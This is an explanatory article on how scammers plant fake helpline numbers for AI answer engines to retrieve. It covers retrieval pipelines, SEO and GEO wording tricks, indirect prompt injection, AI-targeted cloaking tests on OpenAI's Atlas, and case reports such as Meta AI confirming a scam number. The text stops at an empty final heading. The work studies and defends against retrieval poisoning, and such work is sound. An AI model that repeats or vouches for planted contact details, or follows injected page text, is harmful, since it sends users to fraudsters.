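# How scammers plant false information for AI answer engines to retrieve

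## How an answer engine builds a reply from web pages

An answer engine is an AI system that searches the web and writes a direct reply from what it finds. Google AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above Google's ordinary results, are the most widely seen example, with more than 2 billion users by Google's count. ChatGPT search and Perplexity are others. Scammers were publishing fake customer service numbers for search users to find well before these systems existed, and an answer engine can now fetch such a number and repeat it in a fluent reply. This is a form of retrieval poisoning, in which someone places false or manipulative text where the system will fetch it when it answers, without altering the model itself.

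The method underneath is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model as material for its answer. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *SAGEO Arena*, a test environment for this kind of search, write the process as a single expression:

A = G(q, F(q, R(q, D)))

Here q is the question and D is the collection of documents. The retriever R picks a limited number of candidates, the reranker F puts them in order of relevance, and the generator G writes the answer A with its citations. A scammer's page cannot affect A if R misses it, however persuasive the page is. Commercial engines add further steps, which can be illustrated with an ordinary question such as "What is this airline's customer service number?"

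### From the question to a set of pages

Not every answer engine searches the web for every question. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared several engines and found that Perplexity's Sonar always ran a search, while one configuration of OpenAI's GPT-4o searched only for some questions. OpenAI's developer documentation describes the same per-question choice for its current models. When a model answers without searching, web pages published that week can't affect its reply.

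Google shows AI Overviews more often for searches phrased as questions. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. So a traveller who types the airline question as a full sentence is probably more likely to get a composed answer than one who types three keywords, and the scammer doesn't control which the traveller types.

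The answer engine then rewrites the question as search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that the product typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send more specific ones after the first results come back. The user's approximate location and saved memories can affect the wording. Google's version, called query fan-out, generates several related queries and runs them at once. The airline question might become a search for the airline's contact page, another for its refund line and another for its number in the user's country. A fraudster cannot see or edit these queries, but can guess them easily enough and publish a page for each guess. Google's spam policy forbids mass-producing pages in this way to manipulate its AI responses.

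Each query then goes to an index, the stored record of pages that a crawler has visited. The conditions for including a page are mostly technical, and those set by Google and OpenAI don't test whether the page is true. Google requires a page to be in its index and eligible to appear with a snippet, the short extract under a search result. It now also requires the site to be included in its generative features through Search Console, its dashboard for site owners. OpenAI asks that the site allow its crawler to visit.

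A stranger doesn't need a website to put text where an answer engine can find it. Members of the public can post user-generated content (UGC), such as reviews, comments and forum threads, on other people's sites, and much of it is already in the index. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) distinguish open-edit platforms such as Wikipedia, where visitors can change existing text, from append-only ones such as Reddit, where they can add comments below it. Engines also use each other's indexes. OpenAI may pass queries from the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT to Microsoft's Bing, so more than one product can retrieve a planted page that gets into Bing.

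Search engine optimization (SEO), which predates answer engines, is the work of making a page rank higher in search results. Most SEO is legitimate, but black-hat SEO breaks search engines' rules. Google states that its AI features rely on its core ranking systems, so whatever raises a fraudulent page in ordinary search results should also help it in those features.

The sources cited in AI Overviews only partly overlap with ordinary search results. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries and found that, on average, only 18% of the sources returned by either AI Overviews or ordinary search appeared in both. The top-ranked source came from one of the thousand most popular domains for 52.7%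 of queries in ordinary search and 40.0% in AI Overviews.

A page on an obscure site may therefore get into an answer without reaching the first page of results. This is not evidence that AI Overviews favour scam pages. Grossman and colleagues found no significant increase in citations to sites with security threats, and Xu and colleagues rated the cited domains as more credible, on the whole, than the first-page results beside them. Scammers probably have a better opportunity in a data void, a question for which the web has little or no genuine information. If the airline publishes no number for lost property at one airport, planted pages have no genuine number to compete with.

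### From fetched pages to a cited answer

The model often gets only a small part of a page. By default, the research agents that Zhang and colleagues tested got only a search snippet of about 25 words from a Reddit thread, because Reddit blocks the simple requests those agents send. One planted sentence can make up a third or more of that snippet. When an agent gets the full thread, the same sentence appears among thousands of characters of other people's comments, and a length limit may cut it off before the model reads it.

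Designs vary widely at this step. OpenAI's reasoning models can open a page and search within it. In an interview with Search Engine Journal, Perplexity's Dwyer contrasted engines that rank whole documents with engines that store and fetch fragments. The stranger can influence the wording and position of the text. A short, self-contained statement that names the airline and gives a number will survive almost any way of cutting up a page.

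In the generation step, the engine gives the model the question and the extracts, and the model writes a reply based on the extracts. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing or placing content so that answer engines retrieve, cite or repeat it. GEO may be honest or deceptive. Early work on GEO, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that authoritative language, quotations and statistics affect whether a source appears in an answer.

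Kim and colleagues are more doubtful. When they rewrote only the body text of pages to suit the generator, the gains were marginal and the pages did worse at retrieval, so some dropped out before reaching the model. They conclude that SEO and GEO have to be used together. Google tells site owners that they don't need to write specially for AI and that seeking fake "mentions" around the web helps less than it might seem. That may well be right, but Google has an obvious interest in discouraging the practice.

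The model can also misstate accurate material. Xu and colleagues broke AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. Of these claims, 4.1% conflicted with the pages and another 7.0% had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. A wrong digit in the airline's number could come from this step with no scammer involved.

Last, the engine attaches citations, which are only a partial record of the sources it used. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, and AI Overviews display three sources until the user clicks for more. Citations can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Grossman and colleagues describe an AI Overview that named Jake Paul the winner of a boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before the fight. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, contained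 the claim.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the traveller asks for the airline's number and gets a scammer's. At least three different things may have gone wrong.

In *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*, Jacobs reports that a Las Vegas estate broker booking a cruise shuttle got a fake helpline number from an AI Overview. A web page may have stated the false number as fact, and the engine fetched and repeated it. Retrieval and generation both worked as designed, but with bad material.

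A web page may also contain an indirect prompt injection, which is text written to make the model reading the page follow it as an instruction. For instance, a hidden line might direct the model to recommend a particular helpline. A false fact needs only to look like relevant information, but an injected instruction exploits the way the model receives text. The user's question and the fetched page reach the model as one stream of words, so it may follow a sentence that it should have treated only as source material. Keeping commands separate from source material helps prevent this, while better fact-checking would do little.

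The third possibility, which requires no planted page, is that the model may invent a phone number or confirm one that the user supplies. The best-known example dates from May 2024, when Meta's chatbot ran on Llama 3. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters*, which draws on reporting by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes how Dave Gaudreau, a former Manitoba politician, wanted help moving his Facebook app to a new phone. He searched for a support number and found one, but suspected a scam, so he asked Meta AI inside Facebook Messenger whether the number was genuine. The chatbot said it was and that Meta listed it as a support contact, although Meta offered users no telephone support.

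Gaudreau called, and the person who answered talked him into installing another app. The thieves then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card and tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card, but his bank blocked the Bitcoin purchase. PayPal refunded the $500. Meta told CBC that it could not verify the false information and that Meta AI "can sometimes provide incorrect information".

Willison (2024), in *Man caught in scam after AI told him fake Facebook customer support*, called the reply "a total hallucination". That is the most likely explanation, but neither Willison nor heise online identifies any page that the chatbot fetched. If the chatbot had searched and found the scammers' own listing, it would have been repeating planted information, which is hard to distinguish from a hallucination from the outside. The case also doesn't show how often current assistants make this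 mistake.

Retrieval poisoning differs from training-data poisoning, in which an attacker gets false text into the material a developer uses to train a model. The falsehood then becomes part of the model's parameters, so it can appear in answers written without a search, even after the original page is deleted. Retrieval poisoning works faster but does not last as long. It can begin once a search engine has indexed the page and should end when the page disappears from the index. One page can poison both retrieval and training, since developers also collect training text from the public web, but a scammer who wants victims to call this month has little reason to wait for the next model.

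### How often a planted claim gets through

Two rates describe the chance that a planted claim reaches the user. The exposure rate is the share of runs in which planted text is retrieved and reaches the model. The adoption rate is the share of those exposed runs in which the answer repeats the claim. Multiplying them gives the overall chance:

P(claim appears) = exposure rate × adoption rate

In an invented example, someone asks an engine the airline question 1,000 times. In 200 runs the engine fetches a forum comment with the scammer's number, and in 50 of those 200 the answer repeats it. The exposure rate is 20%, the adoption rate is 25%, and the number appears in 5% of all answers. A headline could truthfully report either 25% or 5%, so readers need to know what a published figure is a percentage of. Separating the two rates also shows which one a defence changes. If the forum's moderators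 delete half of the planted comments and exposure falls to 10%, the number appears in only 2.5% of all answers, even though the adoption rate is still 25%.

Zhang and colleagues use the same multiplication in their experiments. They note that it holds there because the products and businesses they promoted were fictional, and none was ever mentioned in a run without exposure to the planted text. A real scam phone number can appear in an answer even when the engine fetched no planted text, so the full expression has a second term for such answers. On Willison's reading, Gaudreau's case belongs entirely to that term, because he typed the number in himself.

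### Why one answer hides the warning signs, and why scammers plant phone numbers

A list of links gives a careful reader several things to go on. Each result carries a web address, so the airline's own domain stands out from an unfamiliar one. Results can also disagree, and a number that appears on one odd page and nowhere else looks suspicious. A composed answer usually settles the disagreement before the user sees it and presents one number in the same even tone it uses for everything else. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* makes a similar point about phone numbers: people learned to trust the ones in ordinary results partly because they could see where each came from. (Seer is a marketing agency, with its own interest in how brands appear in AI answers.)

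The links are still there to check, but few people click them. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by Chapekis and Lieb that users clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages that showed one. That figure covers questions of every kind, and people about to give out a credit card number may check more often. Still, Gaudreau's experience is consistent with this finding. Ordinary search also gave him the scam number, but he remained suspicious until the chatbot confidently gave him the same number.

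A phone number suits this kind of fraud unusually well because it fits easily inside a 25-word snippet and the model can copy it exactly. It is also hard to check by eye. A fake web address has to imitate the brand's name, so a misspelling may expose it, but a phone number contains no brand name to check, and a large airline may have dozens of genuine numbers.

Above all, a scammer's phone number leads to a live conversation. Once the victim dials, no browser warning or spam filter can interrupt the call, and the scammer can answer doubts as they come up. When CBC called the number that Meta AI had confirmed, a man posing as Facebook support gave a name that matched the LinkedIn profile of someone listed as a Facebook employee. The profile's owner denied any involvement.

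## Measurement studies of search spam and fake listings

Before answer engines, most of what researchers knew about fake support numbers came from studies of tech support scams. In these scams, a web page, often disguised as a virus warning, persuades people to phone a "technician" who charges them for a useless repair. The studies measured how scammers got into the search results that many answer engines now use.

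Miramirkhani, Starov and Nikiforakis (2016), in *Dial One for Scam*, built an automated browser called ROBOVIC. For 36 weeks from September 2015, it visited 10,000 likely misspellings of popular web addresses each day, and later 3,000 shortened links as well, because both often lead to malicious advertising. It found tech support scams on 8,698 domains but collected only 1,581 phone numbers. The weekly count of scam domains rose during the study, but the count of phone numbers did not keep pace, so the researchers thought a crackdown on numbers would hurt scammers more than one on domains. Four telephone providers accounted for over 90% of the numbers.

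The team then called 60 scammers and gave them access to disposable virtual machines. The average call lasted 17 minutes and the average charge was $290.90. With volunteers phoning in, the researchers estimated that a typical call centre had 11 people ready to answer.

About 10% of the scam domains used a marketing service that supplied a new phone number each time the page loaded. This probably works poorly on answer engines, because an engine that reads only a page's stored text might find no number or copy one that soon stops working. A scammer who wants an engine to repeat a number therefore has a reason to keep it fixed, which should also make it easier to report and block.

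### Scam pages in ordinary search results

Srinivasan, Alam and colleagues (2017), in *By Hook or by Crook*, measured how often people met these scams on search engines such as Google and Bing. ROBOVIC's figures don't show this because it never ran a search. The researchers derived 2,600 phrases, such as "microsoft tech support", from the wording of 500 known scam sites. They sent the phrases to five search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, every day for eight months in 2016 and 2017, and kept up to 100 results for each phrase.

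Tech support scams accounted for 54% of the 109,657 distinct links in the ordinary results. They accounted for only 17.5% of the domains, because scam domains supplied about 17 links each on average, compared with about three for other domains. The scam shares were higher among advertisements, at 72% of links and 43% of domains.

The 54% figure overstates what a typical searcher saw. The phrases came from scammers' own pages, and only 19.6% of the scam links on Google and 30.4% of those on Bing ever reached the top 25 results. But the researchers excluded high-reputation domains when they looked for scams, so they would not have counted a fake helpline in a forum comment or on a university's website.

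In May 2016, Bing banned advertisements for tech support. The number of scam domains that the researchers found through Bing dropped suddenly, then rose again from July, mostly through ordinary search results. The researchers suspect that the ban caused the drop. If so, the scammers seem to have made up for the lost advertising with search spam fairly quickly.

Srinivasan and colleagues also separated two styles of scam page. Aggressive pages use looping pop-ups and recorded warnings to frighten the visitor, while passive pages look like a normal support site with logos, certificates and a phone number. The median aggressive domain lasted about 9 days and the median passive one about 100, probably because people have to call the number to find out that a passive page is a scam. Passive pages are also the greater concern for answer engines. Pop-ups have no effect on a language model, but a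 retriever is built to find pages that state a company's name and support number.

### Borrowed reputations and networks of PDFs

A newly registered domain has no reputation, so a scammer who wants to rank quickly can put material on someone else's website. *From Attachments to SEO* (Stivala, Graziano and colleagues, 2023) examines clickbait PDFs, a large-scale version of this. These files contain no malware, but the first page shows something to click, such as a fake "I'm not a robot" box, that leads to a harmful or deceptive website.

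The researchers received 176,208 PDFs from the security companies Cisco and InQuest Labs between December 2020 and June 2021 and sorted them by appearance. Three groups made up 89% of the collection. One used the fake robot check and the other two used the video game Roblox as bait. All three reached people mainly through search engines, and they did so with a combination of techniques:

- **Keyword stuffing.** The file's title matches something people search for, and its text repeats related terms. A file that offered a Windows XP download might include "Microsoft" and "crack".
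- **Linking networks.** The later pages contain links to other PDFs in the same group, often a dozen or more, because search engines treat links as a sign that a page matters.
- **Borrowed domains.** The files sit on legitimate websites, which search engines tend to rank sooner than new ones.

Stivala and colleagues tested whether this worked by searching for the titles of newly uploaded PDFs over 60 days from December 2021. They sent 47,795 queries each to Google and Bing and checked the first ten results. Bing returned 6,022 matching PDFs (about 13 per hundred queries) and Google returned 925 (about 2 per hundred). Searching for a file's exact title gives it about the best possible chance of appearing, so Google was evidently keeping most of these PDFs out of its top results. Bing did much worse, which matters for any answer engine that sends queries to it.

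In a follow-up, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns*, Stivala, De Stefano and colleagues (2024) spent 13 months monitoring 4.6 million links taken from clickbait PDFs. About 2.7 million of the links returned a clickbait PDF at least once. Some of the hosts were free website builders that let anyone publish without a credit card or a valid email address. Others were ordinary sites with faulty upload tools. The researchers found 9,800 sites that used at least one of four common editing and upload add-ons, and 55% of those sites ran a vulnerable version.

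The researchers also warned 1,545 affected parties, who together hosted 799,930 of the clickbait PDFs. The warnings led to a statistically significant clean-up, but new PDFs of this kind later appeared on 97% of the notified websites. Most owners had apparently deleted the files without fixing the weakness that let attackers upload them. Removing planted helpline numbers one page at a time may fail for the same reason.

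The bait in these PDFs was a link, not a phone number. A person had to open the file and click, drawn in by the picture on the first page, while the stuffed text and links were aimed at the search engine. Someone planting a fake helpline can leave out the picture and put the number in the text, as some recent campaigns have done, and an answer engine can then repeat it to a user who never opens the file. The borrowed domain may help the file rank and may also make the answer's citation more convincing, because the user sees the name of a respectable host instead of the uploader's.

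Links between the PDFs probably stop mattering once the engine has fetched a page, because the model receives extracts of text, not a map of which pages link to which. A linking network should therefore raise the exposure rate but have little effect on the adoption rate.

### Cloaking, then and now

Cloaking means showing a search engine's crawler a different page from the one people see. The largest campaign that Srinivasan and colleagues found used cloaking and was aimed mainly at Bing users. The scammers ran 452 "support domains", which existed only to rank in search results and send visitors to 662 other domains that hosted the scam. A crawler that visited a support domain directly got a page stuffed with tech support keywords and links, while a person who clicked through from search results went straight to a fake virus warning.

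Keeping the scam content on other domains protected the support domains. Public blocklists covered 26.8% of the domains with scam content across the whole study, but less than 1% of the support domains. The median support domain kept working for about 60 days, so the scammers could keep one search listing and change the scam behind it.

A site can also reverse this deception by sending the false page to answer engines and the clean one to people. SPLX, a company that sells security for AI systems, demonstrated this in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025). Its researchers invented a designer called Zerphina Quortane and gave her a pleasant portfolio website. The server checked each visitor's user agent, the label software uses to identify itself, and sent AI tools a page that called her a "Notorious Product Saboteur". OpenAI's Atlas browser and other AI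 tools repeated the page's accusations.

In a second test, SPLX gave Atlas the web pages of five fictional job candidates. The page for one of them, Natalie Carter, showed human readers a weak résumé and AI crawlers an inflated one. Atlas scored her 88 out of 100, ten points ahead of the next candidate. When the researchers supplied the version shown to humans, she scored 26 and came last.

The tools accepted what the server sent them without checking it against the version that people see. This finding is more useful than the higher score for a better résumé, which is hardly surprising. The tests were also easy, because nobody else had written about Quortane, so her website filled a data void, and the candidates' pages in the hiring test had no competition from other search results. SPLX does not say how many times it ran each test, and it did not test a phone number. A cloaked page with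 a fake airline helpline would still have to compete with the airline's own site.

Cloaking weakens one of the few checks left to the user. In CyberScoop's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser — and others — can be tricked by manipulated web content*, SPLX engineer Ivan Vlahov points out that someone who clicks the citation sees the normal website and may conclude that the chatbot hallucinated. An investigator who opens the link in an ordinary browser could make the same mistake.

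An engine's exposure probably depends on where it gets its pages. If it relies on Google's index, the scammer first has to fool Google, which removes cloaked pages from its results when it catches them. If it fetches pages live under its own name, the scammer needs only one server rule to show it a different page. Vlahov told CyberScoop that OpenAI's terms did not specifically forbid websites from doing this. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the publication's questions.

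### Fake businesses on Google Maps

Searchers also find phone numbers in business listings, which have a dedicated field for them. In *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*, Huang, Grundman and colleagues (2017) studied more than 100,000 listings that appeared on Maps between June 2014 and September 2015 and that Google later suspended for abuse. Google supplied the data and employed four of the seven authors. Locksmiths made up 25.7% of the suspended listings. A typical fake locksmith quoted a low price over the phone, then pressured the customer into paying much more once the job was done.

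Google tried to prevent fake listings by mailing a postcard with a code to each new business address. Scammers collected the postcards from rented boxes at UPS stores, then used a loophole in Google's rules on address changes to move the listings elsewhere. One locksmith verified an address at a UPS store in White Plains, New York, then moved the listing to Yadkinville, North Carolina. The median abusive listing stayed up for 8.6 days. Google has since prohibited bulk registration at most addresses and asks for further verification when a business moves implausibly far, according to UC San Diego's *Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps*.

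Among suspended US listings with a phone number, 69% used an internet telephone number, which is cheap and easy to discard, compared with 11% of active listings. Counting how many listings shared a number was a much poorer way to tell scammers from honest businesses, because the numbers that appeared on the most listings generally belonged to legitimate chains with a shared line.

Abusive listings received 0.5% of all impressions, or appearances in users' search results, which is the study's best-known figure. For locksmiths the share was 11.1%, and in West Harrison, New York, 83.3% of the search results for locksmiths were abusive. Food businesses accounted for 47.1% of the abusive impressions, but their customers often reached the real restaurant while a middleman took a commission.

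The local-search specialist Mike Blumenthal replied sharply to Google's announcement of the study, *Keeping fake listings off Google Maps* (Grundman and Thomas, 2017). In *Spam In, Garbage Out* (2017), he points out that the researchers counted only fakes that Google had caught, so 0.5% is the lowest possible estimate. He cites a stricter check on San Diego plumbers in November 2016, after which 89% of their listings disappeared from view. Blumenthal assumes that most of those were fake, though some honest plumbers may simply have failed to complete the new process. He also objects that the researchers treated every listing as equally visible, but that applies to a separate measure in the paper, since the 0.5% comes from recorded impressions. His main point about uncaught fakes stands, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not estimate how many Google missed.

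In *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?*, Williams (2026) describes a newer tactic in which scammers allegedly add AI-generated pictures with fake phone numbers to the listings of real businesses, without changing the verified number. The evidence is a LinkedIn post by an SEO specialist, who counted more than 150 suspicious images, and a May 2026 complaint on Google's help forum. Neither source includes data on how many people called the fake numbers.

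A photo showing a wrong number should not affect an answer engine that takes the number from the listing's phone field. An engine that also reads text in photos could pick up the wrong number, although neither post describes this happening. The postcard check was meant to show that an owner controlled an address, and it does not protect against a stranger's photo.

### Which questions attract the most scams

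The locksmith figures suggest that the risk depends heavily on what someone asks. Srinivasan and colleagues found that less popular support phrases tended to return more scam links, though almost every phrase returned more than one. Among phrases that people typed into Google 101 to 1,000 times a month, about half returned 28 or more, counting both advertisements and ordinary results.

Paudel and Stringhini (2025), in *LOKI*, built a system that predicts which queries will bring up the most scam websites. They call the quantity it predicts toxicity:

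toxicity = scam websites returned ÷ all websites returned

In their example, a Bing search for "Double my bitcoin quickly" returns 6 scam sites among 20 results, a toxicity of 0.3, while "safe ways to buy bitcoins" returns 2 and scores 0.1. A separate classifier identifies scam sites using 103 features, such as the domain's age and whether the site links to a review service. During training, LOKI uses information from the search results as well as the query, but afterwards it scores a query from its wording alone, so the researchers can rank a very large pool of queries and run only the most promising. Starting from 1,663 known scam sites, they found 52,493 previously unreported ones.

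Before building LOKI, Paudel and Stringhini tested simpler ways to pick out toxic queries, using 4,900 searches. Queries that few advertisers competed for had an average toxicity of about 0.10 for cryptocurrency and money, and 0.21 for medicines and pharmacies. The worst pharmacy queries averaged 0.39. Longer queries were less toxic than these low-competition ones in all five categories tested, though the gap ranged from slight to considerable. Low advertiser competition therefore seems to be a somewhat better warning sign than the detail in a query, which is not reliable.

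These results do not apply directly to the airline question because the researchers removed queries that contained a brand name. They reasoned that a company's own pages and other authoritative sites dominate the results for such queries. That is plausible for "nike air max", but scammers did well on many of the phrases Srinivasan and colleagues used that also name a brand, such as "norton antivirus technical support". A company usually has thousands of pages about its products and perhaps one with its phone number, so including a brand name in a query may protect shoppers better than people who need help.

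Answer engines rewrite the user's question, so a popular question with fairly clean results could turn into several narrower queries that few people type and few legitimate pages compete for. Neither study tested this.

Toxicity also differs from the exposure rate. Paudel and Stringhini counted an average of 85 websites per query, far more than most engines are likely to read for a simple question, so a query can be toxic overall while its first few results are clean. Toxicity can also understate exposure, because LOKI's classifier rates each website as a whole. A fake helpline in a comment on a reputable forum adds nothing to the score, even if it is the first thing an answer engine retrieves.

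## Case reports of fake helplines and planted reviews

In the summer of 2025, security companies began reporting that AI answers were repeating fake helpline numbers. Most of the planting methods they described were familiar from older search spam. The link between the planted content and AI answers was new, and the evidence for it varies considerably across the four main investigations.

ZeroFox, which sells brand monitoring, published a short alert, *SEO Poisoning Is Abusing LLMs* (2025), in July. Woodard's *Engine Fault* (2025), a study for the threat intelligence company Cyjax, followed in October. In December, Aurascape, which sells software for controlling how employees use AI, published its findings on Emirates and British Airways. Vigilance Security published the largest investigation, Dark Sourcery, in September 2026. Three Israeli researchers carried it out, and Globes' *Israeli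 experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026) describe it.

### Where scammers put the numbers

ZeroFox's analysts searched for how to contact a travel company. One of the first results on Bing was a PDF with false contact details in the University of Michigan's shared file storage. They then found dozens more PDFs there, all posted within the previous 24 hours, with fake numbers for companies in several industries. Fake numbers also appeared on the sites of the University of Texas, Texas A&M, the University of Maryland and the Pennsylvania Gaming Control Board. Unlike older clickbait PDFs, these files lured victims with fake numbers in the text itself.

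The scammers then posted the same material on Goodreads, a book review site, and on Zoho Desk, a service companies use for help pages. They also put links to it in long lists on Pastebin, a site for sharing plain text. ZeroFox thinks they did this to get the files indexed. Doing so would also have put the same phone number on several unrelated websites, which could look like corroboration to a model or a careful reader.

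It is less clear how scammers get onto the respectable sites. Aurascape describes the government and university sites as compromised. In *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, a column for the travel site The Points Guy, consumer advocate Couch-Friedman (2026) writes that scammers hack into the sites and hide the PDFs from administrators. But ZeroFox advises site owners to put a login or an anti-bot check on their upload pages, which suggests that some sites let anyone upload a file. Both explanations are plausible, and uploading a file to an open page requires almost no skill.

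Scammers can use review and video sites even more easily. Aurascape found Yelp reviews and YouTube descriptions stuffed with airline names, "customer care" phrases and the same fraudulent numbers. *AI Search Poisoning*, the Frank on Fraud newsletter's summary of Aurascape's work, mentions low-quality videos on YouTube channels with throwaway names such as "Travelsupport-q4n". The videos hardly matter, because an engine can read the description without them. Fake reviews are usually meant to change what people think of a business, but the ones on Yelp only had to put an airline's name next to a phone number.

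The scammers in Woodard's case built more than 154 fake support pages for 14 airlines, including KLM, Delta and Lufthansa. They put them all on pages.dev, a free hosting service run by Cloudflare, rather than relying on a university's reputation. ZeroFox had told companies in July to watch for pages.dev addresses.

Every page in Woodard's study listed the same phone number, whichever airline it supposedly represented. Aurascape likewise got a single number for both Emirates and British Airways. Reusing a number lets a scammer run one line for every brand, and it fits the earlier finding that tech support scammers had far fewer phone numbers than domains. A shared number is also a warning sign that an answer engine could easily check for, since rival airlines don't normally share a reservations line. The sign isn't perfect, because a legitimate travel agency may take bookings for both.

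The Dark Sourcery researchers built a detection system that had found active attacks on 374 well-known brands by September 2026. Globes reports that the brands include Lufthansa, Emirates, Airbnb, TripAdvisor, Chase and Wells Fargo, and that thousands of new malicious posts appear each day on government and academic websites and on social networks. According to NEWSru.co.il, the scammers plant false email addresses and links as well as phone numbers.

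### Wording the text for a machine

ZeroFox found that many of the planted pages had questions as titles, such as "How do I speak to someone at" followed by a company's name. Aurascape found the same question-and-answer format. The technology site Gizmodo, citing Aurascape's full report, adds that the scammers copied the exact wording people were likely to type, used simple lists, and repeated the brand name and number several times in one document.

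This might work because a retriever selects text that resembles the query, and the same question is about as close a match as possible. The false answer comes in the next sentence, so a short extract will often include both. Repetition helps when an engine splits a page into pieces, because more of them will contain the number. One page about Singapore Airlines in Woodard's study gave it nine times. That page also had no visual styling, which would put off many human visitors but makes no difference to a crawler.

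The scammers in Woodard's study also prepared for different wordings of the question. Their KLM page listed other phrases people might search for, modelled on Google's related searches. Each site's front page linked to ten more fake help pages, with addresses built from phrases such as "usa contact numbers". Covering many phrases suits answer engines that split a question into several queries.

Scammers were trying to supply ready-made answers for machines to display before AI answers existed. Woodard also describes an inactive campaign against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that used FAQ markup, code that labels a page as the answer to a particular question. The question was how to speak to a live agent, and the answer was a fake phone number. Google can show such answers in a drop-down box among its ordinary results.

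Aurascape describes the newer campaigns as a form of GEO in which the scammer tries to publish "the single piece of content that the AI assistant chooses". That may be the aim, but none of the four investigations compared a question-and-answer page with a plain one on the same site, so the formatting is mostly evidence of what scammers believe works.

Dark Sourcery also reports that scammers write phone numbers with emoji and unusual Unicode characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns codes to text characters, includes several versions of each digit. A simple filter that looks for ordinary digits will miss the others, and so could a moderator who searches a forum for a known scam number, but a language model can often read them as the same number. Software can convert unusual digits to ordinary ones before checking them, so this looks like one of the easier problems to fix. Globes doesn't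 report which filters the scammers got past, or how often.

### Which assistants repeated the numbers

Researchers at Aurascape asked an assistant, which Gizmodo identifies as Perplexity, for the "official Emirates Airlines reservations number". The assistant gave them a scam call centre's number and labelled it the official hotline. When they asked about booking a British Airways flight, it gave the same US number as a "commonly used" reservations line. Google's AI Overviews gave several fraudulent numbers for Emirates and step-by-step booking instructions.

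According to Frank on Fraud, the AI Overview cited ten sources, some of which appeared to be government and university websites. If one group of scammers wrote all ten pages, together they are no stronger evidence than a single page.

Aurascape also reports that in "multiple tests" the assistants gave an airline's correct details but drew on pages that contained scam numbers. In the terms used earlier, this is exposure without adoption, and a user would not notice it from the answer. Qi Deng, Aurascape's lead security researcher, predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before more of these sources affect the answers. The same result can also be read as reassuring, because the assistants retrieved both genuine and false numbers and gave the genuine ones. Aurascape's announcement doesn't include how many tests ended each way, so it is hard to judge how serious the risk is.

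ZeroFox had described a very similar campaign more than four months earlier, so the company's belief that this is the first real one of its kind is hard to accept as it stands.

Gizmodo could not reproduce the Emirates result. When its reporter asked for the airline's customer support number, Perplexity recommended the contact channels on Emirates' own website. When the reporter pressed for a number, it replied that there were several conflicting ones online, many from third-party agencies, and that it could not vouch for any of them. It also warned about numbers in "search results or PDFs".

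That warning suggests that planted pages, or at least articles about them, were still reaching the model. If so, exposure continued but adoption had fallen, at least in this conversation. Gizmodo's explanation is that AI companies were starting to take notice. Perplexity may also have found news coverage of Aurascape's report, which would have provided some genuine information to compete with the planted pages. The difference in questions may have mattered too, since Aurascape asked for the "official" reservations number and Gizmodo asked for customer support, and a small change like that can alter which pages an engine fetches.

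News coverage can also do some harm by repeating the planted text. Gizmodo's article reproduces a line with the airline's name next to the scam number, and an answer engine that extracted only that line would get the false claim without the warning around it. ZeroFox and Cyjax also print scam numbers, for good reason, since other companies can then block them. Leaving out a few digits in the public version would avoid the problem.

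ZeroFox gives little evidence about AI answers. Its alert includes one Google answer that presented a number from a University of Texas PDF as genuine. The company says it got the same result with other numbers and brands, but doesn't say how many it tried. It also states that Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot score sources partly by domain, rating .edu and .gov addresses as more trustworthy. This may be true, but ZeroFox offers no test of it. An equally simple explanation is that these sites rank well in ordinary search and the AI systems use those results.

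Woodard's only example of an AI answer comes from a Reddit user who wanted to contact United Airlines and complained that Google's AI had given them the number from the pages.dev campaign. If the complaint is accurate, scammers may not need a university's web address to get a fake number into AI answers. But the same number could also have been on more reputable sites that Woodard didn't find.

The two press accounts of Dark Sourcery name ChatGPT, Gemini and Google AI Overviews as systems that repeated planted details, though NEWSru.co.il specifies that this happened in some cases. The figure of 374 is the number of brands that scammers were attacking, but neither account includes the number of brands for which an assistant gave out a fake contact.

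### Copies that survive a takedown

Deleting a planted page doesn't correct the answers at once. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) includes a statement from OpenAI about a fake cruise helpline that ChatGPT had repeated. Many of the pages that ChatGPT had cited for it seemed to be gone already, OpenAI said, and its information can take time to update after that. (The Post discloses that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.)

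Dark Sourcery reports that answer engines continue to get the false numbers from copies of deleted pages kept on Archive.org, a public library of saved web pages. Globes concludes that any individual takedown is futile.

Calling it futile to remove the original seems too strong. An engine can't use the archived copy unless it finds it, and removing the original must at least reduce the number of places where the claim appears. There is also a little evidence that corrections can work. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) mentions a Reddit user who got a scam number for British Airways from an AI Overview and reported it. Three months later, the user wrote that the answer was now right, but it is unclear whether Google changed the answer or somebody removed the pages behind it.

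Archived copies make repeated clean-ups less effective than they look. Even after a university deletes a planted PDF, the text may remain available at an address the university doesn't control.

### What happens on the call

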